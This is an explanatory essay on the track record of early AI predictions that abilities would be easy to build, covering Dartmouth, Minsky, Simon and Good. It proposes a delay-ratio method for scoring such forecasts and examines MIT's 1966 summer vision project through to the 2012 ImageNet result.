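# Claims that a mental ability would be easy to build: the track record and its use in forecasting

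## What it means to say that a mental ability will be easy to build

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Since the 1950s, its researchers have predicted when machines would see, translate, play chess or reason about everyday life. Many of these predictions were claims of ease, meaning claims that someone could build the ability soon, cheaply or by a known method. Other people, including some in the field, made claims of difficulty, meaning claims that the same abilities were very far off or that no machine would ever have them. Enough time has passed to check many claims of both kinds against what happened.

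### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. In it, they asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had written his doctoral thesis on nerve nets and the brain. The other two applicants were Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory.

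Their first paragraph contains a conjecture, an aim and a promise, which later readers have often confused. The conjecture is that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It has no date attached, so it could be true even if the work took three centuries. The aim was to find out how machines might use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The promise was much smaller. McCarthy and colleagues thought that a well-chosen group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, but they did not say how big an advance had to be to count as significant.

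The four also attached their own research plans, some of which were even more cautious. Minsky hoped that by the summer he would have a model that was almost ready to program, of a machine that builds an internal picture of its surroundings and tests solutions in it before acting. Rochester wanted a machine that would show originality. He thought that either copying the brain or writing programs for a suitable class of problems would probably work eventually, but he could not tell "how many years or generations it would take".

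Nobody promised a thinking machine by September, although people often tell the story that way. Judith Hertog wrote in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the conference did not come close to the thinking machine McCarthy had envisioned. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) read the whole Dartmouth proposal and found no great overconfidence in it, but they still judged its predictions "very wrong" because every task in it turned out much harder than the four proposers had claimed. That judgment seems too harsh, because the proposal presents the tasks as things to attempt, and its only forecast about them is the sentence on a significant advance.

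Their classification of the proposal as a plan is more useful than their verdict. A plan is a conditional prediction that if someone does one thing, another will follow, and here the condition never held. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, and its officer Robert Morison called the grant "a modest gamble". Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reconstructed the summer from participants' notes. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who was working on machine induction, stayed throughout. Between three and eight people came to a typical session. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working on chess as a shared project. Minsky was firmly against it, Shannon was lukewarm, and no joint project followed. Julian Bigelow,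 another participant, doubted that thinking machines would be much good within a few years.

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy remembered no real joint work and called the direct scientific results meager. Nearly two decades later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI but didn't get one, so he had evidently hoped for more than the four put in writing. His main explanation was that the participants kept to their own research agendas. This only partly excuses the forecast, because it was also optimistic to expect ten scientists to drop their own work for a summer.

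### What treating an ability as a faculty assumes

The proposal's list of topics divides intelligence into parts, and most later predictions did the same. A cognitive faculty is a mental ability that people treat as one thing to build, such as seeing, translating or reasoning about everyday situations. People who treat an ability this way make three assumptions, each of which can be wrong on its own: that the ability is separate from the rest of the mind, that someone can specify what it consists of, and that a team can then build it without building everything else.

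The proposal's boldest case is creativity. McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that creative thinking differs from competent, unimaginative thinking by the addition of some randomness, which intuition must guide. They presented this conjecture as attractive but clearly incomplete. On this view, making a working problem-solver creative is close to just adding random numbers, and nearly all the difficulty is in guiding the randomness. Rochester saw this difficulty. In his own plan, he imagined a computer that generated a random number once in every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction. He wrote that the likely result was chaos, after which the machine would do something forbidden or stop.

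Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. These researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them elsewhere. But it turned out that a program could play chess with few other mental abilities. Chess programs do not even know that they are chess programs, as McCarthy noted in 2006, and building them did little to produce those other abilities.

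Shannon gave the clearest early warning about specification. At a 1961 panel that Muehlhauser quotes at length, Shannon granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But one machine can imitate another only if someone can describe the other in exact detail, and nobody could describe the brain that way. The Dartmouth conjecture depends on such a description. Two years later, Shannon also doubted that translation could be built separately from other abilities. He thought a computer would need at least a primitive notion of the meaning of what it was translating to get first-rate results, which makes building a translator a much larger task than it sounds.

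By the end of the 1960s some of the field's leaders had moved the same way. In the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application to the US defence department's research agency, the M.I.T. group wrote that the most important problems now lay in "using many different kinds of knowledge in the same system", which they expected to be the most direct path to common sense.

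Ray Solomonoff had argued something similar at Dartmouth. In notes quoted by Grace Solomonoff, he recommended working lightly on many problems that humans can solve, to find out what the problems have in common. He thought that if a machine learned from only one formal system of logic, the rules it picked up would probably be useless for problems such as trigonometric identities. Most of the others there preferred a narrow domain such as chess, checkers or plane geometry. This was reasonable, because a narrow problem gives a program something definite to succeed or fail at.

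### Four senses of "easy"

"Easy" most often means soon. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within the next century at all, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989. His guess is one of the few in Muehlhauser's collection of early forecasts with an explicit margin of error.

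Easy can also mean cheap. Good's 1962 estimate gave a date of 1978 and a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The Dartmouth proposal also presented the work as cheap, on a far smaller scale. Its budget was modest, and although McCarthy and colleagues allowed that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, they held that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who thought such a machine was nearly sufficient had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

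"Easy" can also mean that a known method will produce the ability. In his remark about originality, Rochester claimed only this. He named two approaches, expected that either would eventually succeed, and declined to guess how long they would take.

The last sense is that the work needs no new idea, so that only labour, money and machines are missing. This sounds like having a known method, but the two come apart, and the Dartmouth proposal contains a neat illustration. If a machine can check whether an answer is right, McCarthy and colleagues observed, then one way to solve the problem is to try every possible answer in order. The method is known, complete and, for most interesting problems, hopelessly slow. To make it practical, someone has to think of a way to skip most of the answers. McCarthy had one such idea at the workshop itself, on seeing a chess program that Alex Bernstein of IBM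 was writing. It was alpha-beta pruning, a rule for ignoring lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. (Bernstein was unconvinced.)

McCarthy later became the best-known advocate of the view that progress was limited mainly by a lack of ideas. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years. His view explains the wide range, since people can schedule engineering at least roughly but can't predict when someone will find a missing idea.

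A single claim can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Programs of the time chose a move by searching ahead through possible continuations. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the reigning champion in 1997, also relied on searching ahead, but on much faster hardware. Simon's date was thirty years too early, even though the basic method was already known when he made the prediction.

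The ambiguity lets forecasters make a claim in one sense and later defend it in another. Checking an old prediction therefore requires establishing which sense the forecaster intended and what the success criterion was, meaning the observable result that would show the claim had come true.

### From hand-written rules to language models

For the first decades, researchers mostly wrote the rules themselves. The most prominent program shown at Dartmouth was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon wrote to prove theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Programs like this work by search. They generate the possible first steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, until some chain of steps reaches the goal. The number of chains multiplies at every step, so programmers added heuristics, which are rules of thumb about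 which steps to try first.

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and the disappointments came towards the end of that period. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, after which funding for neural network research fell to almost nothing. The British government used the Lighthill report of 1973 to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities. The common technical problem behind these setbacks was that methods that worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones.

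Historians call such slumps AI winters, but they disagree on the dates. Lecture slides from ACM India (2026) date the first to 1974 to 1980 and the second to 1987 to 1993. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser cites, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times, because the promise of applications kept attracting funding. The phrase comes from researchers, who used it at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues that expectations were too high again.

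The second wave of excitement about AI came from expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task as hand-written rules. One, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful narrow products and that few experts of the time were forecasting human-level machines.

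Learning from data displaced hand-written rules. In this approach, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a program, example by example, until its outputs fit the examples. The program is now usually a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The idea is older than the Dartmouth workshop (Minsky had helped build a small learning machine of this kind in 1950), but it came to dominate the field only in the 2010s, with large datasets and fast chips. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions.

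Such models do not fit well with the idea of a faculty. One network, trained mainly on one task, can translate, write programs and answer questions about everyday situations, and no engineer specified any of these abilities beforehand. The engineers can describe the training procedure exactly, but not how the finished network translates a sentence. A new field, interpretability, studies what a network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does. Researchers are now looking for the kind of exact description Shannon demanded, but after the machine already works.

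People now make claims about how easy or hard interpretability will be to achieve. Interpretability and the automation of safety research are both alignment-relevant capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system or its developers that change how safely people can build and use the system. Estimates of when such abilities will arrive shape decisions, much as estimates about translation once shaped research budgets. A developer who expects reliable tools for reading a model's internal workings within two years may put off other safeguards, and will have neither the tools nor the safeguards if the tools arrive late. A government that believes a dangerous ability is decades away has little reason to write rules for it this year, and the ability may arrive before the rules are written.

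## How to check and score a past claim

Most people who repeat an old prediction about AI took it from somebody else's book or article, often without its date or the sentence that followed it. Checking such a prediction therefore takes some work before any arithmetic. The steps, in order, are:

1. Find the original words and the date on which the claimant wrote or spoke them.
2. Read them in context.
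3. Restate the claim so that some observation could prove it false, without making it stronger or weaker than it was.
4. Fix the success criterion.
5. Find out when, if ever, someone first met that criterion.
6. Divide the time it took by the time claimed, which gives the delay ratio.
7. Record whether the method the claimant had in mind is the one that worked.

The last step is needed because people can get a date right by luck. If someone in 1980 expected hand-written rules to produce good translation by 2015, and learning from data produced it at about that time instead, the correct date is little reason to trust their next forecast more.

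### Finding the words: Minsky in *Life* magazine

In November 1970, *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article reported Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, and within months its powers would be incalculable. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers, many of whom found the timetable a bit wishful and wanted to allow 15 years.

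People still cite the remark as Minsky's own. *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net*, for example, calls it a "bold claim" that Minsky made to a journalist writing about "Shakey the Dog".

Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence. The historian Pamela McCorduck reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, and in an interview for a 1997 book Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that his team never demonstrated anything to Darrach, because it was switching computer systems at the time. If that is true, Darrach invented the article's opening scene, in which he follows the robot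 down a corridor and watches it push a ramp up to a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The case against Darrach has some gaps. Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal, and he lists its contents among his open questions. Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's line that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. Minsky was also certainly an optimist. In his own 1967 book, he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

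The 1967 sentence is the one to score, because nobody disputes that Minsky wrote it. The *Life* quotation should not be on any list of his predictions. It would distort the list badly by adding one of the worst scores, based on some of the weakest evidence. No machine in 2026 can do everything in Darrach's description, so the delay ratio would already be at least 7, even using the eight-year end of the range.

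*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts only what the forecaster wrote at the time, because people unconsciously edit their memories of what they predicted. It applies this rule to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in 1965 and later said he had never called its achievements impossible. The rule excludes Minsky's recollection about the four hundred years, but not his denial, because he was disputing that the words were his at all and, by Crevier's account, did so immediately.

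Even careful copies can contain small changes. In Darrach's article, the machine will "begin to educate itself", but in Muehlhauser's transcription it will "be able to educate itself". This changes the prediction from an event to an ability, which could in principle arrive years earlier.

### Reading the next sentence: Simon's twenty years

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (RealClearHistory, 2020) dates the line to 1965 and says Simon was "wrong of course". That date is five years too late, probably because Simon reprinted the essay in a 1965 book. The error slightly favors Simon because it moves his deadline from 1980 to 1985.

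The line comes from an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future. Simon introduced it with the word "technologically" and began the next sentence with "economically", where he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in three areas. These were jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving that follow no set procedure, and some face-to-face services.

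Comparative advantage is the economist's term for being relatively better at something. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person and twice as much digging. If there are not enough machines for both jobs, it is more productive to put them on the bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though the machines are better diggers.

Muehlhauser concludes from the context that Simon may not have been predicting anything like human-level machine intelligence. This seems only half right. The later sentences limit what Simon predicted about employment but not what he predicted about capability, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. The passage therefore contains two claims that need separate scores.

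The claim about employment did well. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". He contrasts them with Simon's better-known predictions about AI, although one of the best known comes from this same essay. The claim about capability did badly, because machines still cannot do every kind of manual work in 2026, 66 years later, which puts the ratio above 3.3. A lenient scorer could restrict the claim to office work, since the essay is about running a company, but it is hard to argue that machines could do all office work before the 2020s, so the ratio would still be 3 or more.

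### Which kinds of prediction can get a score

Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types. The examples below are theirs. Only a prediction that includes a time can have a delay ratio, so much of what people have said about AI can't be scored this way.

| Type | Example | Can it have a delay ratio? |
|---|---|---|
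| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | Yes, once the scorer has fixed what counts as success |
| Scenarios: if certain conditions hold, an outcome follows | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment follows | Only if the conditions come about and the forecaster said how soon the outcome would follow |
| Plans: if someone does a certain thing, they will reach a goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI | Only if someone carries out the plan and the planner said how long it would take |
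| Issues and metastatements: problems with an approach, or statements about the whole field | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology | No, although events can prove some of them false |

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Armstrong and colleagues give Turing's estimate in their introduction as a 30% pass rate by 2000, but their list of types shortens this to an AI that passes. A program that fooled three judges in ten would meet the first version and arguably fail the second.

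A dated claim can still be hard to score if its terms are vague or the forecaster's confidence is unknown. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts forecasts that people can now judge with forecasts that they can't. A 1972 forecast said atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. A 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Old forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but very poor if they gave each one 90%.

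Armstrong and colleagues warn against rewording a vague or philosophical claim to rescue it. They recommend using the most reasonable falsifiable version, whether or not the scorer likes the argument. Their own handling of the philosopher John Lucas shows how difficult that is. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, which a human can see to be true. Armstrong and colleagues extract from this the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs, which they admit is weaker than what Lucas said. The prediction may be worth testing, but if it came true, Lucas should not be credited with showing that AI is impossible.

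They also classify predictions by the forecaster's method, and list six methods. A causal model derives the outcome from known causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster taking the outside view chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and expects the same pattern, so the prediction depends on which cases the forecaster treats as similar. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many forecasters combine methods. For example, a forecaster may use Moore's law to predict when computers will reach a certain speed, but usually needs expert judgement to say that this speed is enough for AI.

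### The delay ratio

The definition is

delay ratio = T(actual) / T(claimed)

where T(claimed) is the time from the statement to the predicted date, and T(actual) is the time from the statement to the date on which someone met the success criterion. Simon's ten years for a chess champion turned into forty, so that ratio is 4.

Ratios should be compared and averaged on a logarithmic scale. If another forecaster had given chess 160 years, the ratio would be 0.25, and both forecasters would have been wrong by a factor of four, in opposite directions. But the ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is a little over 2, which makes the pair look too optimistic. This happens because optimistic errors can take any value above 1, while pessimistic errors all fall between 0 and 1. The base-10 logarithms of the two ratios are about 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero. This corresponds to a ratio of 1, or no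 overall bias in either direction.

An open claim, one whose criterion nobody has met yet, enters the record as a lower bound. If someone promised an ability within ten years and it is still missing after thirty, the ratio is above 3, and the bound rises every year. A bound below 1 means only that the deadline hasn't passed. Leaving out open claims would make forecasters look better than they were, because the claims still open long after their deadlines include some of the worst misses. Treating the bound as the final ratio has the same effect, but a smaller one. The median can often be computed while some claims are still open. In an invented record of 0.5, 1.2, 3, above 4 and above 6, the median is 3 however long the last two take, but nobody can compute the average yet.

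Two kinds of claim fit the formula badly. The first says that something will happen "within" a given time, which sets a deadline. If machines had done all human work by 1970, Simon's ratio would have been 0.5, but his claim would still have been true. The second says that something is impossible. Such a claim is false if someone later builds the thing, but it gives no predicted time to use as the denominator, so these claims need a separate count.

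### Good's guess, worked through

I. J. Good's guess about the artificial brain is a useful test because he gave both a central figure and a margin. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) prints a lecture he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958, so the forecast period starts on that day. He guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 13.3 to 30 years. The range extends 6.7 years below the central figure and 10 years above it, but it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

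The score then depends on what Good meant by "really useful". He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near a "critical size". He seems to have meant the point at which a machine could design a better one. After that he expected an explosion, in which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

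On a lenient reading, the criterion is a general machine that large numbers of people find useful for many kinds of intellectual work. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, is a reasonable candidate, and it gives a T(actual) of 64 years and a ratio of 3.2. On a strict reading, the criterion is Good's explosion with all its consequences. This had not happened by December 2026, so the claim is open after 68 years and the ratio is above 3.4. Unusually, the ratio cannot exceed 5, because Good made his guess only for the case in which someone succeeds within a century, which he thought more likely than not. If December 2058 passes without success, the guess lapses and there is no ratio.

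Good missed by a factor of 3.2, but his margin of error was a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the miss was log 3.2 / log 1.5, or about 2.9 times his margin. He did not say how sure he was that the answer would fall within that margin. If it was roughly one standard deviation, a miss this large on the late side should happen about once in 500 guesses. So his margin was much too narrow, although he deserves credit for stating one.

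Good did much better on the method. He expected efficient machines to combine a general-purpose computer with at least partly random networks, and he thought that random initial connections would save the designer from planning everything. Developers today do start a neural network with random connection strengths and let training adjust them. He was less right in expecting ordinary programs to do the conscious, step-by-step part of thinking, since language models do much of that in the network itself.

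Good kept revising his estimates. His 1958 guess implied the end of 1978, and in 1962 he again named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1958 and 1970, the time he thought remained grew from 20 years to 24. On strict readings, the ratios are now above 4.0 for the 1962 date and above 2.3 for the 1970 date. Anyone compiling a record should decide in advance whether to count Good once or four times, because his guesses were not independent.

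### Choosing the criterion after the fact

The main hazard in scoring a past claim is that the scorer usually knows the outcome before choosing the success criterion. Someone who wanted to vindicate Good could point to R1, the expert system for configuring computer orders, which was clearly useful by 1986. Counting R1 as the artificial brain gives a T(actual) of about 27 years and a ratio of about 1.4, which is inside Good's range. Only his remark about the critical size rules this out, and a scorer who had read just the famous sentence would not know about that remark.

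The record of the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and gave these to nine volunteers to judge, in random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The verdict was true or weakly true in 42% of the assessments. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were. A percentage of hits also favours vague forecasters, since a vague prediction can come true in more ways.

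Independent judges help, but they can still disagree about vaguely worded forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes a panel of eight experts who rated 100 technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The panel judged about 45% of them accurate. Its members agreed well on forecasts with a plain meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but poorly on ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

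The practical remedy is to report the ratio twice, under a lenient criterion and a strict one, both of which the claimant's own text must allow. The scorer still chooses the criteria, but readers can see and dispute the choice. If both ratios are well above 1, as they are for Good's guess and for Simon's claim about capability, the claim was too optimistic under either reading. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below it, the claim was too vague to count for either side. Open Philanthropy gives a good example from 1964, a forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks had thousands of users within that period, but billions only long afterward.

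## Computer vision and the summer project of 1966

Computer vision is the part of AI that tries to get a machine to work out what is in front of a camera. The best-known story about its early optimism is that somebody at M.I.T. gave a student the summer of 1966 to solve it. The surviving written plan is more modest than the story, but still far too optimistic.

### What Papert planned

Seymour Papert's *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July 1966, was a plan for the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose the task partly because it could be divided into pieces that people could work on separately.

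Papert set three general goals. The primary goal, figure-ground analysis, was to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The second, region description, was to work out the shape and surface properties of each part. The final goal, object identification, was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. He already expected the first two to be inseparable in practice, because a program can't tell an object from its background without analysing shapes and surfaces.

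The dated targets were narrower. In July the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a uniform colour or texture on each face and an even background. In August the first priority was similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it or a cylindrical battery. After that the group would try things like tools and cups.

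Papert divided the system into ten parts and named eleven people to write or advise on them. Speciner, in connection with Gosper, would write functions that measured brightness through colour filters, ratios between those readings, and texture. Simpson would write programs to choose the functions suited to a given scene. Sussman would find connected regions where the chosen properties stayed constant, and Lamport's program would track which parts of the picture the system had investigated. White, Geffner and Simpson would describe the curves around each region. Henneman, Guzman and Sussman would name the objects.

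To name objects, Papert proposed pattern-action rules, each pairing a description with an action to take when a region fits it. In his example, a region is probably the side of a cylinder if its outline consists of a straight line, an outward curve, another straight line and an inward curve, with opposite segments parallel.

### How the plan became a legend

In the popular version, Marvin Minsky usually hands out the work. According to the caption of the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, he assigned the problem to "a couple of undergrads" and expected them to solve it by the end of the summer. Margaret Boden's 2006 history of cognitive science mentions only one undergraduate, Gerald Sussman. She took the story from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI.

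Minsky disputed the story. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, an email to his laboratory's mailing list, recalled Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naïve. According to Turk, Minsky said the project had one specific early goal, and his group put Sussman in charge to bring in a fresh perspective. This is a second-hand report of what an interested party said long afterwards, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Papert's text supports Minsky's account of the project's scope.

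The staff lists also contradict the story of a lone student. Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings, but Project MAC, the M.I.T. computing programme that included the AI group, listed Guzman and Geffner as research assistants that year, and Gosper and Lamport as research staff. Leslie Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing, writes in *Summer Vision Programs* that he spent the summer programming for the project in Lisp, though he does not remember the memo that describes his programs.

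The group also had earlier work to build on. Lawrence Roberts had written an M.I.T. thesis in 1963 on recovering three-dimensional solids from photographs, and Project MAC's report for the year to July 1966 has an entry on a program for recognising brick shapes. The July target was therefore a fairly small step. The plan went badly wrong with the August target, because Papert allowed about eight weeks in all to get from plain bricks to cups.

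### What M.I.T. had achieved by 1973

By the spring of 1968 the group had a computer, a camera and a mechanical arm working together. The system could locate blocks on a table, stack them into a tower or sort them by size, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968). Minsky told the magazine that he did not like to predict how far AI could get with existing ideas.

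Minsky and Papert made one shorter forecast that year. They expected to show the computer a structure of children's blocks "some time in 1969" and have it build a copy. The forecast appears in an annual report that they reprinted at the end of their *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). Lazebnik's lecture slides *Computer vision* date the copying demonstration to 1970. Measured from mid-1968 to the end of each year, the delay ratio is about 1.7, which is good for this field.

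*Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, written around early 1971 by Patrick Winston, who worked on the system, describes the copying machine's world as white, flat-faced objects, mainly bricks and wedges. The objects could overlap, which Papert had not asked for in July 1966, but the program that looked for edges rarely found every edge. Winston wrote that some of the problems had proved "unexpectedly hard".

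In their December 1970 proposal to ARPA (reprinted by Daily Papert), which funded the work, Minsky and Papert acknowledged that current systems worked well only in artificially clean scenes with few shadows or reflections. Handling a desk littered with books, pens and telephones was still a goal. They added that "we still scarcely understand textures at all", more than four years after Papert had assigned the texture functions to Speciner.

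According to Minsky and Papert's (1973) *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, the M.I.T. system still handled only flat-faced solids with uniform surfaces in June 1973. It therefore could not handle balls or cylinders, two of the three shapes on Papert's list for July 1966.

The same proposal sets new milestones, and Minsky and Papert wrote that they would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years. In one, a person would tell the computer in ordinary English that the third diode in the row on the left of a circuit board was probably defective. The computer, which had never seen that board, would check the diode and replace it if necessary. In another, a robot would make a cup of instant coffee. No machine could do the circuit-board task in 1976 or in 2003, so its delay ratio is above 10. By 1973 the group understood in detail why its earlier programs had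 failed, but this did not make its forecasts more cautious.

### Why hand-written rules broke down

Papert's plan relied on properties that stay constant across a surface and change at its edge. Colour ratios are a sensible choice because they stay the same when the light dims. If a point on a red brick reads 60 through a red filter and 30 through a green one, halving the light lowers the readings to 30 and 15, but the ratio is still 2. If the lamp's reflection adds 100 to both original readings, however, the ratio drops to 160/130, or about 1.2, and the program finds a new region in the middle of the brick. A looser tolerance would merge the highlight with the rest of the brick, but it would also merge the brick with any neighbour of a similar colour.

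Even very simple real scenes are full of misleading changes in brightness. Minsky and Papert's 1969 report describes measurements that Arnold Griffith made of three dull white cubes against a dark background, lit by one lamp. The brightness plots showed the outer edges of the cubes, but also a highlight along a front edge, a reflection of one cube in the top of another, a crack, two shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt. Some real edges between faces showed only faintly. A program that looks for sudden changes in brightness will therefore detect false edges and miss some real ones.

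Texture, such as the writing on a cigarette pack, breaks one face into dozens of small regions, none of which has the outline of a pack. Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, changes the outline that the rules depend on. If a brick stands in front of a cylinder, the cylinder's side may have six segments instead of four, and the rule for cylinders no longer applies. The programmer can add a rule for half-hidden cylinders, then another for half-hidden cylinders in shadow, but the combinations multiply faster than anyone can write rules for them.

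Mistakes also accumulate. If ten modules are each correct 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds only about 35% of the time. Winston reported that the group had at first believed it could write a good general program for each job and run the programs in order, from camera to arm. "However we cannot make such a system work", he wrote, and he did not think its prospects were good.

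The group responded with a design it called heterarchy, in which later modules can send work back to earlier ones. If a region has an odd dent in its outline, for example, one module flags it, a second proposes where a missing edge might run, and a third checks just that strip of the picture again. This was an improvement because checking for an edge in one known place is much easier than finding every edge in the scene. But the proposals relied on hand-coded knowledge of bricks. Guzman's program for grouping surfaces into objects had the same limit. It handled many drawings of blocks well, but Winston reported that attempts to make it as good as people had produced only a hodge-podge of weaker and weaker rules.

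### What learned features changed

Researchers spent the next four decades mostly developing better hand-designed methods. Lazebnik's slides list several that became dead ends and others that lasted, such as reliable edge detectors and the geometry of combining several views. Useful narrow successes included a well-known face detector in 2001, but programs remained very unreliable at naming ordinary objects in ordinary photographs.

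The turning point came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Contestants had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and a program was counted as correct on a picture if the right label was among its five best guesses. A neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

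Their network was convolutional, meaning that it slid the same small filters across the whole picture. It had eight layers that learned from data, each working on the output of the one before. Training set the filters and the rest of the network's roughly 60 million connection strengths. The lowest layer learned detectors for edges and patches of colour, much like those the M.I.T. group had tried to write by hand, while higher layers responded to more complicated patterns. The three researchers also altered the colours of the training pictures at random but kept the labels the same, so that the network learned to ignore changes in lighting.

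This result also shows that M.I.T.'s diagnosis was partly wrong. Winston, Minsky and Papert had all blamed the one-way chain of stages, but the network that won in 2012 is one too. The difference seems to be that different people wrote the M.I.T. modules to do separate jobs, and each module made firm decisions, such as whether a line was an edge. In the network, training adjusts all the layers together to improve the final answer, and the early layers pass on graded evidence that later layers can outweigh.

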